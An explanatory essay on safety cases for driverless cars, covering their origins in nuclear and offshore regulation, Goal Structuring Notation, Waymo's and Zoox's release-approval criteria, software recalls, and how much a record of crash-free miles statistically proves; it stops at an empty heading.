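# Safety cases for deployed autonomous systems, and the use of a good safety record to justify later changes

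## What a safety case is, and why changes put it at risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators in Britain have written safety cases for decades, offshore oil companies adopted the practice later, and driverless car companies now do the same. Driverless cars receive new software throughout their working lives. With each update, the developer has to decide how much of what it learned from the old version still holds for the new one, and a long record of safe driving is the evidence it is most tempted to reuse. That record can be good evidence, but it can also lead people to accept a change they would otherwise have refused.

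A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a safety case might claim that a full school minibus can safely cross an old bridge. The evidence is that an engineer left ten tonnes of sandbags on the bridge for a day and found no crack or lasting bend. The argument links the evidence to the claim. The full minibus weighs four tonnes, less than half the test load, and the bridge has not changed since the test.

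Now suppose the school buys a nine-tonne coach. The engineer's measurements are still correct, but "well under half" is no longer true, and someone has to make a new argument that one tonne of margin is enough.

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a safety case as having the same three parts. A claim might be that reactor fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in, both in normal running and in anticipated faults. The evidence might be calculations, test results or operating experience, so a good record has a legitimate place in a safety case from the start. The guide also calls for a case to state the limits of its validity, including time periods and assumptions.

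Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a set of safety-case templates for autonomous systems that "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly. In real cases, engineers therefore split it into branches of smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. A claim that they assert without justification is an assumption, such as "The bridge has not changed since the test." A later change makes this kind of assumption false.

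### From reactors and oil platforms

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the practice to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires every British nuclear plant to have a licence. An adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. The practice spread next to chemical works, after a badly executed modification to a plant at Flixborough led to an accident in 1974. Several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped, and the explosion killed 28 people. Rules introduced in 1984 required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites.

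None of this applied to the offshore industry when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. According to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that officials had inspected the platform regularly, but that the operator's senior managers were too easily satisfied that they were maintaining safety. Cullen wanted operators to prepare safety cases, which the regulator would have to accept before any new installation started work and would review continuously afterwards. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

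Writing these cases revealed old changes that nobody had fully thought through. Wilkinson describes a platform from the 1970s that its operator had modified to take an extra pipeline from another field. The operator noticed excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves only while preparing the safety case, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

A well-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. ONR's guide reprints the criticisms that Charles Haddon-Cave made after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft and 14 service personnel over Afghanistan in 2006. He found that people who write poor cases argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and describe an ageing aircraft as it was originally designed. They then file the document away and stop using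 it. Engineers could access the full Nimrod case from only one computer terminal.

### The vocabulary of driverless cars

Safety cases reached driverless vehicles largely through UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety cases as best practice in the industry since then. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, builds its safety case.

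An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as road types, speeds and weather. A release is a version of the software that the developer has approved for use across a fleet. A configuration is the exact combination of software, hardware, vehicle and use that an approval covers, so one release on two car models makes two configurations.

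No ADS is free of risk. The industry usually defines "safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the risk remaining after all protective measures (the residual risk) is low enough to accept. Favarò and colleagues adopt a definition from the international standards, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. The top claim of a driverless car's safety case therefore depends on a value judgement as well as measurement.

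Three standards cover different parts of the technical work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but cannot cope with the situation, as when low sun blinds a camera. UL 4600 covers the safety case and the topics it must address. According to the extract that GlobalSpec publishes, the standard's scope includes updates, upgrades and changes in the surroundings.

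UL 4600 sets no performance criteria or pass mark, according to its publisher, UL. A developer can follow it closely and still choose how much risk is acceptable, as Waymo does with its own acceptance criteria. Under Cullen's scheme, by contrast, an outside regulator had to accept the case. In 2021 Waymo proposed that American regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases.

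### What changes after approval

Developers go on altering a system, or the way they use it, long after the first approval:

- They edit ordinary code to fix a fault or add a function.
- They retrain a model, that is, they run the learning process again on more or different data.
- They fit new sensors, or put the same software into a different vehicle.
- They widen the ODD to take in freeways, snow or another city.
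- They adopt a bolder driving style, in which the car accepts smaller gaps in traffic or hesitates less.
- They reduce supervision, by taking the safety driver out of the seat or giving each remote worker more cars to look after.
- They enlarge the fleet.

Growth in the fleet is easy to overlook as a change because no single car changes. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in ten million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A hundred cars will meet it about once every two years, and 3,000 cars will meet it 15 times a year. A flaw that never showed up in the small fleet will then show up regularly, and the staff who handle emergencies will have more of them.

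An engineer who edits a few lines of ordinary code can usually trace what else depends on them. Retraining a machine-learning model is harder to check because it changes a great many parameters at once, and nobody can tell from reading them which responses have changed. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that established engineering procedures can handle changes to conventional software, but they think changes to machine-learning components will almost certainly need extra checks, including repeating earlier tests.

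Evidence applies to the configuration and setting in which engineers gathered it. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo likewise judges whether a specific configuration is ready for a specific deployment, described by the vehicle, the operations around it, the ODD and the intended scale. They add that reviewers also draw on field data from earlier releases. This is sensible, since a new release starts with no miles of its own, but it means that part of each decision rests on the behaviour of software that the company is about to replace.

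Some evidence survives a change better than other evidence. A brake test still holds after an edit to the route planner. A crash rate is far more fragile, because it is the joint product of code, sensors, streets, weather, fleet size and staff, and a change to any one of them may move it. (Older industries have "proven in use" rules for deciding when past service counts towards a component's reliability.)

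In mid-November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several of them entered active construction zones. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the company maintains its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks, meaning the crash rates of human drivers on similar roads. Waymo and California could both be right, because a fleet's average over all its miles can be excellent while one part of the ODD has a serious flaw. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so a record that counted only crashes would not have revealed this flaw.

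### Two ways a record works as a licence

One way to use a good record is as evidence that the changed system is safe. In the bridge example, someone might point out that the minibus has crossed every day for ten years and conclude that the coach will get across too. This is a factual conclusion that may be right, and more testing can help show whether it is. To support it, the person needs a reason to think the coach is like the minibus in the ways that affect whether the bridge will hold.

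Other people treat the margin of safety as something they may use up. If the bridge held ten tonnes and the minibus weighs four, they see six tonnes of unused capacity. A robotaxi company might similarly reason that because its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, it can let them merge more briskly, employ fewer remote staff or grow faster. People who reason this way need not believe that the change is harmless, only that the result will still be good enough. Judging that means deciding who should bear how much risk and for whose convenience, which testing alone cannot settle.

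I don't think spending a margin is always wrong, and few safety engineers would say so either.

A car so cautious that it blocks traffic creates its own hazards, and if driverless miles replace more dangerous human ones, expanding the fleet faster may prevent injuries even at a slightly higher crash rate. But safety margins usually exist to cover what engineers don't know, and an uneventful record doesn't show that they have since learned it. ONR lists "unjustified erosion of conservatism" among the symptoms of a weak safety case. This happens when someone uses up an allowance for one specific uncertainty to compensate for a weakness elsewhere.

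The two kinds of reasoning also create a problem when combined. A company measures its margin on the old configuration, uses up some of it by changing the configuration, and then no longer knows how much is left. This is hard to notice when each change is small. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the risk of a crash by 10 per cent. Each release looks about as safe as the one before, yet together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Comparing the latest release with the original could reveal this increase, while comparing each release with the previous one might not. ONR's guide also lists the failure to consider the cumulative impact of many modifications.

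### Recalls, and the danger of leaving things alone

Some changes are corrections that the law requires. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, and it doesn't always require taking the vehicle to a garage. The booklet *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives two grounds for a recall: a vehicle does not comply with a federal safety standard, or it has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. The manufacturer must then notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the problem for free.

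When the remedy is software, the manufacturer can send it over the air. Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, calls this a virtual recall and argues that an easy fix does not make the underlying danger less serious. The usual formalities still apply, so the company must mail every owner a letter even if the car already has the fix (Bloomberg Law, *Over the air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers*).

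A recall is thus different from an update, as two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 show. One concerned intersections where officers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for that one yet, so it kept its cars off freeways. Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that service on city streets continued as normal. Smith notes that an update which improves an already reasonably safe system is not a recall. A retrained model or a bolder driving style can therefore reach every car without a recall, so a list of recalls is a poor guide to how much a fleet has changed.

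A rule that any change voids all earlier evidence would be simple but dangerous, because a developer that discovered its cars were misreading police officers would have to leave the fault in place while it built up a new record. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, which may be greater when there is a critical flaw. ONR similarly says that, in the safety reviews nuclear sites carry out every ten years or so, planning the whole programme of improvements should not unnecessarily delay the obviously beneficial ones. Smith expects some decisions that once took weeks to take seconds, including whether to disable a defective feature or leave it running until a fix is ready, and how much to test the fix.

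A quick fix may still fail. Waymo completed a software recall in November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. That count does not prove the update useless, because the cars then spent a full year on the road, where more incidents could occur. But it does show that installing a remedy on every car is no evidence that the remedy works. Wagner and Carlan warn developers not to set low initial standards in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

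Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence a particular change makes invalid, so that developers can keep the rest of the safety case. Wagner and Carlan want developers to structure a safety case from the outset so that foreseeable changes affect as little of it as possible. In the bridge example, the engineer must reassess the load because of the coach, but need not survey the riverbed again.

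## How developers argue that a driverless system is safe enough

Developers can work out which claims a change undermines only if someone has written the argument out piece by piece. Many safety engineers do this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows an argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. Claims are "goals" (G) and pieces of evidence are "solutions" (Sn). A "strategy" (S) explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. "Context" (C) defines the terms, and "assumptions" (A) are labelled separately.

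### A small safety case, step by step

Engineers usually build these trees with a method that Tim Kelly devised at the University of York, summarised in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). They state a claim, define its terms and choose a strategy for supporting it. They then write down the strategy's assumptions and the smaller claims it leads to. They repeat these steps for each smaller claim until they reach claims that evidence can support directly.

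Suppose a company wants to run Release 8 of its software on one city's surface streets (its roads other than freeways). The claim "Release 8 is acceptably safe" means little until the company defines which car, roads and weather it covers, and what counts as acceptable. The company then needs a strategy for arguing the claim. One option, used by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, is to split it by type of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to people. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

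The claim "the car drives safely" is still too broad to test. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing each hazardous situation in three parts: what the vehicle is doing, what is around it, and what it decides. In one example, a car is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is already on it, and the car decides to enter. The company can then claim that its car doesn't do this, and collect evidence for that claim.

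The finished case might look like this example, in which the figures are invented. A real case would have many claims under each type of hazard, not just one.

- G1. Release 8 is acceptably safe, with no human driver, on the city's surface streets.
  - C1. "Release 8" means this software in the company's current car, with its current sensors and remote staff.
  - C2. "Surface streets" means public roads with speed limits up to 40 mph, in dry weather or moderate rain. The car avoids roundabouts when it rains after dark.
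  - C3. "Acceptably safe" means that every hazard in the company's hazard log meets a target that the company set before testing.
  - S1. Argue separately about each type of hazard.
    - A1. The hazard log includes every serious hazard on these streets.
    - G2 (architectural). The car stops safely if its main computer fails.
      - Sn1. Engineers cut the main computer's power 400 times on a test track, and the backup computer stopped the car safely every time.
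    - G3 (behavioural). The car does not enter a roundabout in front of a cyclist.
      - A2. Simulated cyclists move, and show up on the sensors, as real ones do.
      - Sn2. In 5,000 simulated approaches, the car always waited for the cyclist.
      - D1. On rainy nights, the real sensors may notice a cyclist later than the simulated ones do.
      - Answer to D1. Engineers tried a dummy cyclist on a wet track at night, and the car noticed it half a second late. When they added this delay to the simulator, the car pulled out in front of the cyclist in 12 of the 5,000 approaches. The company therefore ruled out roundabouts on rainy nights (see C2).
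    - G4 (operational). When a car asks for help, a remote worker answers within 30 seconds at least 99 per cent of the time.
      - A3. The fleet has no more than 50 cars.
      - Sn3. Staff met this target in an eight-week trial with 50 cars.

D1 is a defeater, a reason the argument might fail. The engineers found the doubt was justified, so the company narrowed its claim. If they had only explained why the simulator was probably good enough, the cyclist would still be in danger.

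The layout also makes it easier to see how a change affects the argument. If the company buys another 150 cars, A3 becomes false and the trial no longer supports G4, but the tests of the backup computer still count. Release 9 would undermine more of the argument, because C1 applies to the whole tree.

A1 is the hardest part to defend. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a vehicle might meet too many situations on an urban street for anyone to list them all. They recommend asking experienced reviewers to look for gaps in the list and checking it against what vehicles encounter in service. They also want engineers to consider the effects of the system misreading its surroundings. A car that mistakenly detects a cyclist may stop for no visible reason, and the driver behind may run into it, so excessive caution belongs in the hazard log too. They ask for a separate argument that the system stays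 safe outside its intended conditions, for instance when moderate rain turns into a downpour.

Engineers also need reasons to trust the evidence, such as checks on the simulator or on the testers' competence. Hawkins would put these reasons into separate "confidence arguments", each linked to the relevant point in the argument tree. He thinks that mixing them with the claims about hazards makes documents rambling and the risks easy to miss.

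None of this settles C3, because Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. For an American robotaxi, the company largely sets that definition itself, because the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026).

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's safety case consists of tables in plain language rather than a tree diagram, as Favarò and colleagues explained in 2023. For each of its test methods, Waymo argues that the criterion for passing is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the release meets it. Two further columns list the limitations of each argument and the counter-arguments to it.

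Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out the criteria. Some cover performance (how well the car drives), and others cover process (whether staff have done the safety work thoroughly). Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that it applies the same analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

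| What it measures | Criterion | What reviewers look at | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a model driver | Performance |
| Crashes | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Performance |
| Crashes | High severity assessment | Driving in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Performance |
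| Crashes | Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance |
| Everyday conduct | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Performance |
| Everyday conduct | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Performance |
| Preparation | System safety | Whether staff have analysed the hazards and verified the safeguards | Process |
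| Preparation | Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and dealt with ways to attack the system | Mostly process |
| Preparation | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has a passing test, and how risky the gaps are | Process |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug, assuming the worst plausible outcome | Mostly process |
| Known problems | Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve the remaining risks on time | Process |
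| Known problems | Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet and act on new dangers | Process |

Favarò and colleagues give system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. They don't classify cybersecurity or conservative severity estimates, but both depend mainly on whether staff have found and handled problems.

Waymo needs criteria for both its safety process and the car's performance, because staff can complete every hazard analysis on schedule and still overlook a hazard, and a car can do well in tests that leave out the situations it handles badly. But process criteria are easier to meet without making the car safer. Under risk management, for example, staff must escalate any risk that remains above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it. The criterion requires them to review and approve each escalated issue and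 keep to the deadlines for resolving it, so a release can pass with some of these issues still open.

### Who approves a release, and on what basis

Each test method at Waymo has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets and writes a report on each new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets in advance and can attach conditions such as mileage caps or a phased deployment.

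Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, so its managers can't easily lower them for a release they are keen to launch. Outsiders can't check this because the paper contains no numerical targets, and one threshold is written as ">X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets.

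The board has no formula for combining the twelve results either. Favarò and colleagues think that nobody can currently add up the risks from such different sources of harm, so Waymo weighs the results qualitatively, and no criterion takes priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues also write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked whole deployments. In 2023 they wrote that a missed target delays approval. Both statements can be true if the board sometimes accepts a missed target after investigating it, but Waymo doesn't publish how often that happens.

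Leaving room for judgement makes sense because a formula can't allow for a danger that nobody foresaw when they wrote it. But a board under pressure to launch can also use that freedom to explain away the one bad result out of twelve.

When Waymo's reviewers add field data from earlier releases to their tests of a new one, they use only data from configurations they still consider "behaviorally relevant". Predicted collision risk, for example, draws on collisions and near misses from past operations, including simulations of how those events might have gone differently. Reviewers also compare the new release with earlier ones to find improvements and regressions (things the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong). Favarò and colleagues say that how much Waymo relies on each kind of data may depend on how much the system has changed. They give no rule for deciding when old data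 stops being relevant, although a wrong decision could make a risky release look well tested.

### Zoox adds up the risks

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could not collect millions of supervised miles in its robotaxi because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. Qi Hommes, the vice president in charge of system design, told Axios that the company had to rely more on analysis and simulation. Human drivers do supervise new software in modified test cars before Zoox clears it for driverless use.

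In August 2026, Zoox published the framework behind its safety case. The framework's main measure is an estimate of how many miles Zoox vehicles will travel per collision, per injury and per death. Zoox calculates this by adding the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations, including mistakes by remote staff. The estimate must meet the company's targets before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations.

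Suppose the software causes two injuries per ten million miles, faults in the vehicle cause 0.5, and mistakes in operations cause another 0.5. That makes three in total, or one injury every 3.3 million miles. If a new release halves the injuries from software, the company could give each remote worker many more cars and let injuries from operations rise to 1.5. The total would still be three, so a company that looked only at the total could let supervision get worse as the driving improved.

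Zoox limits such trade-offs with separate requirements. It acknowledges that its total doesn't adequately cover rare emergencies, so the robotaxi must also do at least as well as competent human drivers in a set of simulated emergencies. Zoox also sets requirements for components such as sensors, and tracks near misses, traffic violations and operational safety.

Hommes believes that no other company adds up all its risks in this way, while Waymo says that nobody can yet do it for such different sources of harm. The total is only as reliable as the weakest estimate in it, and a remote worker's chance of making a mistake in an unfamiliar emergency is very hard to estimate. Still, a definite prediction is easier to prove wrong than an overall judgement. Hommes says that three million miles of driving have given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance can help check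 the collision estimate, but fatal crashes are so rare that it provides little evidence about deaths.

Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company never defines "significantly" or gives a current figure for its fleet. Three weeks before publishing its safety framework, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene. If that software had gone through the framework's approval process, the process missed a serious hazard.

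### Public frameworks from Aurora and Edge Case Research

Aurora, a driverless truck company, has published the top four levels of its safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Wagner and Carlan trace this framework to Uber's former self-driving division, which Aurora acquired in 2021. The framework has five main claims. Three are about the vehicle: it drives proficiently in normal operation, it fails safely, and it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that Aurora keeps evaluating and improving the vehicle and its safety processes, and that the company is trustworthy. The published levels show what Aurora has to prove, but readers would need the evidence to judge whether it has.

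Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy framework, developed at the safety firm Edge Case Research, is a safety case template for any developer. Its top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough for its operational design domain. Under "Live It Right", the developer argues that its organisation has a sound safety culture. "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers safety in service.

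Before launch, no company has enough driverless miles to show statistically that its system is safer than human drivers. Wagner and Carlan propose that companies instead rely on a "positive trust balance", basing the decision to launch on testing, rigorous engineering, safety culture and a commitment to learn from what happens afterwards.

To put that commitment into practice, they supplement the evidence for each claim with safety performance indicators, which show when the claim may have become false. In the example above, the company could track how often remote workers take longer than 30 seconds to answer. If that happened more than 1 per cent of the time, G4 would be false and the company would have to respond, if necessary by grounding the fleet. For the cyclist claim, it might track near misses or how often the sensors detect a cyclist late. These indicators can reveal a problem before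 anyone gets hurt.

### Three yardsticks for "safe enough"

Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and would have 70 if none of them were drunk, tired or distracted. A driverless fleet with 80 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but not as safe as an attentive one. A second fleet, with 50 crashes, does better than both kinds of driver. But if ten of those crashes happen because its cars pull out in front of cyclists, the fleet has a dangerous flaw that doesn't show in its total number of crashes.

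Comparison with the average driver is appealing because fewer people get hurt if driverless cars crash less often than the drivers they replace, and no more severely. Companies can also calculate the human benchmark from public data. Zoox, for example, uses government crash records and adjusts them for the mix of speed limits on the roads its vehicles use. But the average includes drunk drivers, so it is a lower standard than most people would set for a driver they hired. The comparison also doesn't show who gets hurt. A fleet could protect its passengers so well that it causes less harm overall than human drivers do, even if it endangers pedestrians more.

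Waymo therefore also compares its cars with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road. Engineers put this model and Waymo's software into the same simulated emergencies, then compare how often each crashes and how badly people would be hurt. The software must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios, so good results with other cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists. The test depends on realistic assumptions about how quickly an attentive person reacts. It also covers only conflicts that other road users start, so a car could pass it and still cause conflicts of its own.

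Both comparisons could miss the flaw with cyclists, just as a count of crashes would have missed Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes. Favarò and colleagues therefore want developers to look for unreasonable risk in individual behaviours as well.

Taken alone, the check on individual behaviours could be too strict. No driver handles every situation well, and if a city bans a fleet over one flaw when the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers, more people may get hurt. Some people see this as a conflict between utilitarians, who want the best overall outcome, and deontologists, who think certain conduct is wrong whatever the outcome. Favarò and colleagues want developers to use both kinds of measure and call the choice between them a false one. The two measures are often compatible because a company can restrict the behaviour and keep the service, as the company in the example did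 when it ruled out roundabouts on rainy nights.

Developers who use several benchmarks need to decide how to handle conflicting results before they see them, because a company that can choose its benchmark afterwards can nearly always find one that its new release passes. Hawkins and colleagues add that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one, so a direct comparison with human drivers may not be a good way to judge whether a release is safe enough.

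### Bias, hindsight and self-assessment

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her main objections is that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown this bias to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to avoid. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept this one as credible.

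GSN may make the problem worse, because authors write the conclusion first and then fill in the support beneath it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod crash, warned engineers in a speech that a GSN argument can become a self-fulfilling prophecy (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and thought people took false comfort from their complexity.

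The usual advice is that developers should try to break their own safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want them to search vigorously for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Hawkins would have engineers look for challenges after adding each layer of claims, before they continue. Some engineers also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

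Waymo's template includes a column for counter-arguments. Safety experts who did not develop the company's test methods lead the team that writes the case, and an additional internal reviewer then checks for bias. These are sensible precautions, but the template describes the column as a place for notes on the "rejection of alternatives". Outsiders can't see how often an objection has changed a decision, which would be better evidence of an open mind than a list of counter-arguments.

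Leveson also criticises safety cases written after a system is finished, when it is too late to influence the design. The Nimrod case is a notorious example. The aircraft had been in service for decades when its original manufacturers began writing the case, which took them about four years. In the supposedly complete version, about 40 per cent of the risks remained open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated that record as a reason not to look for the dangers a safety case was supposed to find.

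Habli and colleagues reply that developers don't always leave safety cases until the end. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and have front-line crews and maintainers help write them. He also agreed with two York researchers that people writing safety cases should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". To argue that the risks are controlled, they at least have to identify them first.

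Waymo is a less clear-cut example. In 2023 it was running a driverless service in Arizona and California while still developing its formal safety case. Favarò and colleagues respond that the company's test methods and approval process already existed and had guided those launches, and that the company uses the formal case to document and challenge them. That is a reasonable defence as long as the people writing the case can still stop a release. If they can only describe how Waymo approved it, their case has much the same weakness as the Nimrod case.

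Waymo and Zoox also set their own targets and decide whether they have met them. Even Waymo's independent reviewer is internal. Publishing the method lets outsiders look for mistakes in it, but they can't confirm a result without the targets and evidence.

Outside assessors could examine this material in confidence. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a way to evaluate both the argument and the quality of the evidence, which Wagner has applied to safety cases from several developers. He says systematic methods for such evaluations remain underdeveloped. His own method includes comparing a developer's argument with previously reviewed ones, so assessors may need someone else to look for the gaps that he and Carlan left in one of these, the Open Autonomy case.

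Outside assessment doesn't guarantee a thorough review either. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Auditors who worked like that at Waymo could confirm that the Safety Board had approved its targets in advance and still not ask whether those targets were strict enough.

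## What a record of safe driving can prove

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. How much this record proves about their safety depends on how rare the feared event is and whether the software changed over those miles. The calculation is simplest for a system that never changes.

### No crashes in n miles

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of crashing in every mile. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − r, and through n miles with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). A clean record over n miles would have only a 5 per cent chance if rn were about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), which means a crash rate of about 3/n per mile.

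After n miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about 3/n per mile. A car that has gone 300,000 miles without a crash might still crash once every 100,000 miles on average.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It is easy to misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the car is safe. If 20 companies each ran a fleet with a crash rate exactly at the limit, about one of them would have a spotless record by luck, and that company would have the most reason to publish its record.

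Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have had to do it without a death. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

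One death would have raised the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit after one event is roughly 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a car injures people less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, at least with respect to deaths and injuries.

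### Waymo's miles and the human benchmark

A fleet in commercial service covers these distances much faster. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
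|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Someone reports any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent than human drivers', those with cyclists 86 per cent and those with motorcyclists 82 per cent. The serious-injury result rests on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, but that gap is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. Even the upper limit on the expected number of crashes for a fleet that had three is below eight over that distance.

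The figure of 58 crashes is a more likely source of error because it is an estimate. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because busy central districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

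American drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" crashes. It doesn't do this for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes both cars' miles. Counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and might lead someone to conclude wrongly that the robotaxis were no safer.

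Other differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Its cars also drive empty some of the time, when they have no occupants who could be injured. The airbag figures suggest that this explains little of the gap, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Newer vehicles don't explain much of it either. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles, and Waymo reports that injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers overall and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models.

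Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do the same for human drivers. The rule would still favour a robotaxi that often stopped in odd places and made other drivers swerve into each other.

### What outsiders found

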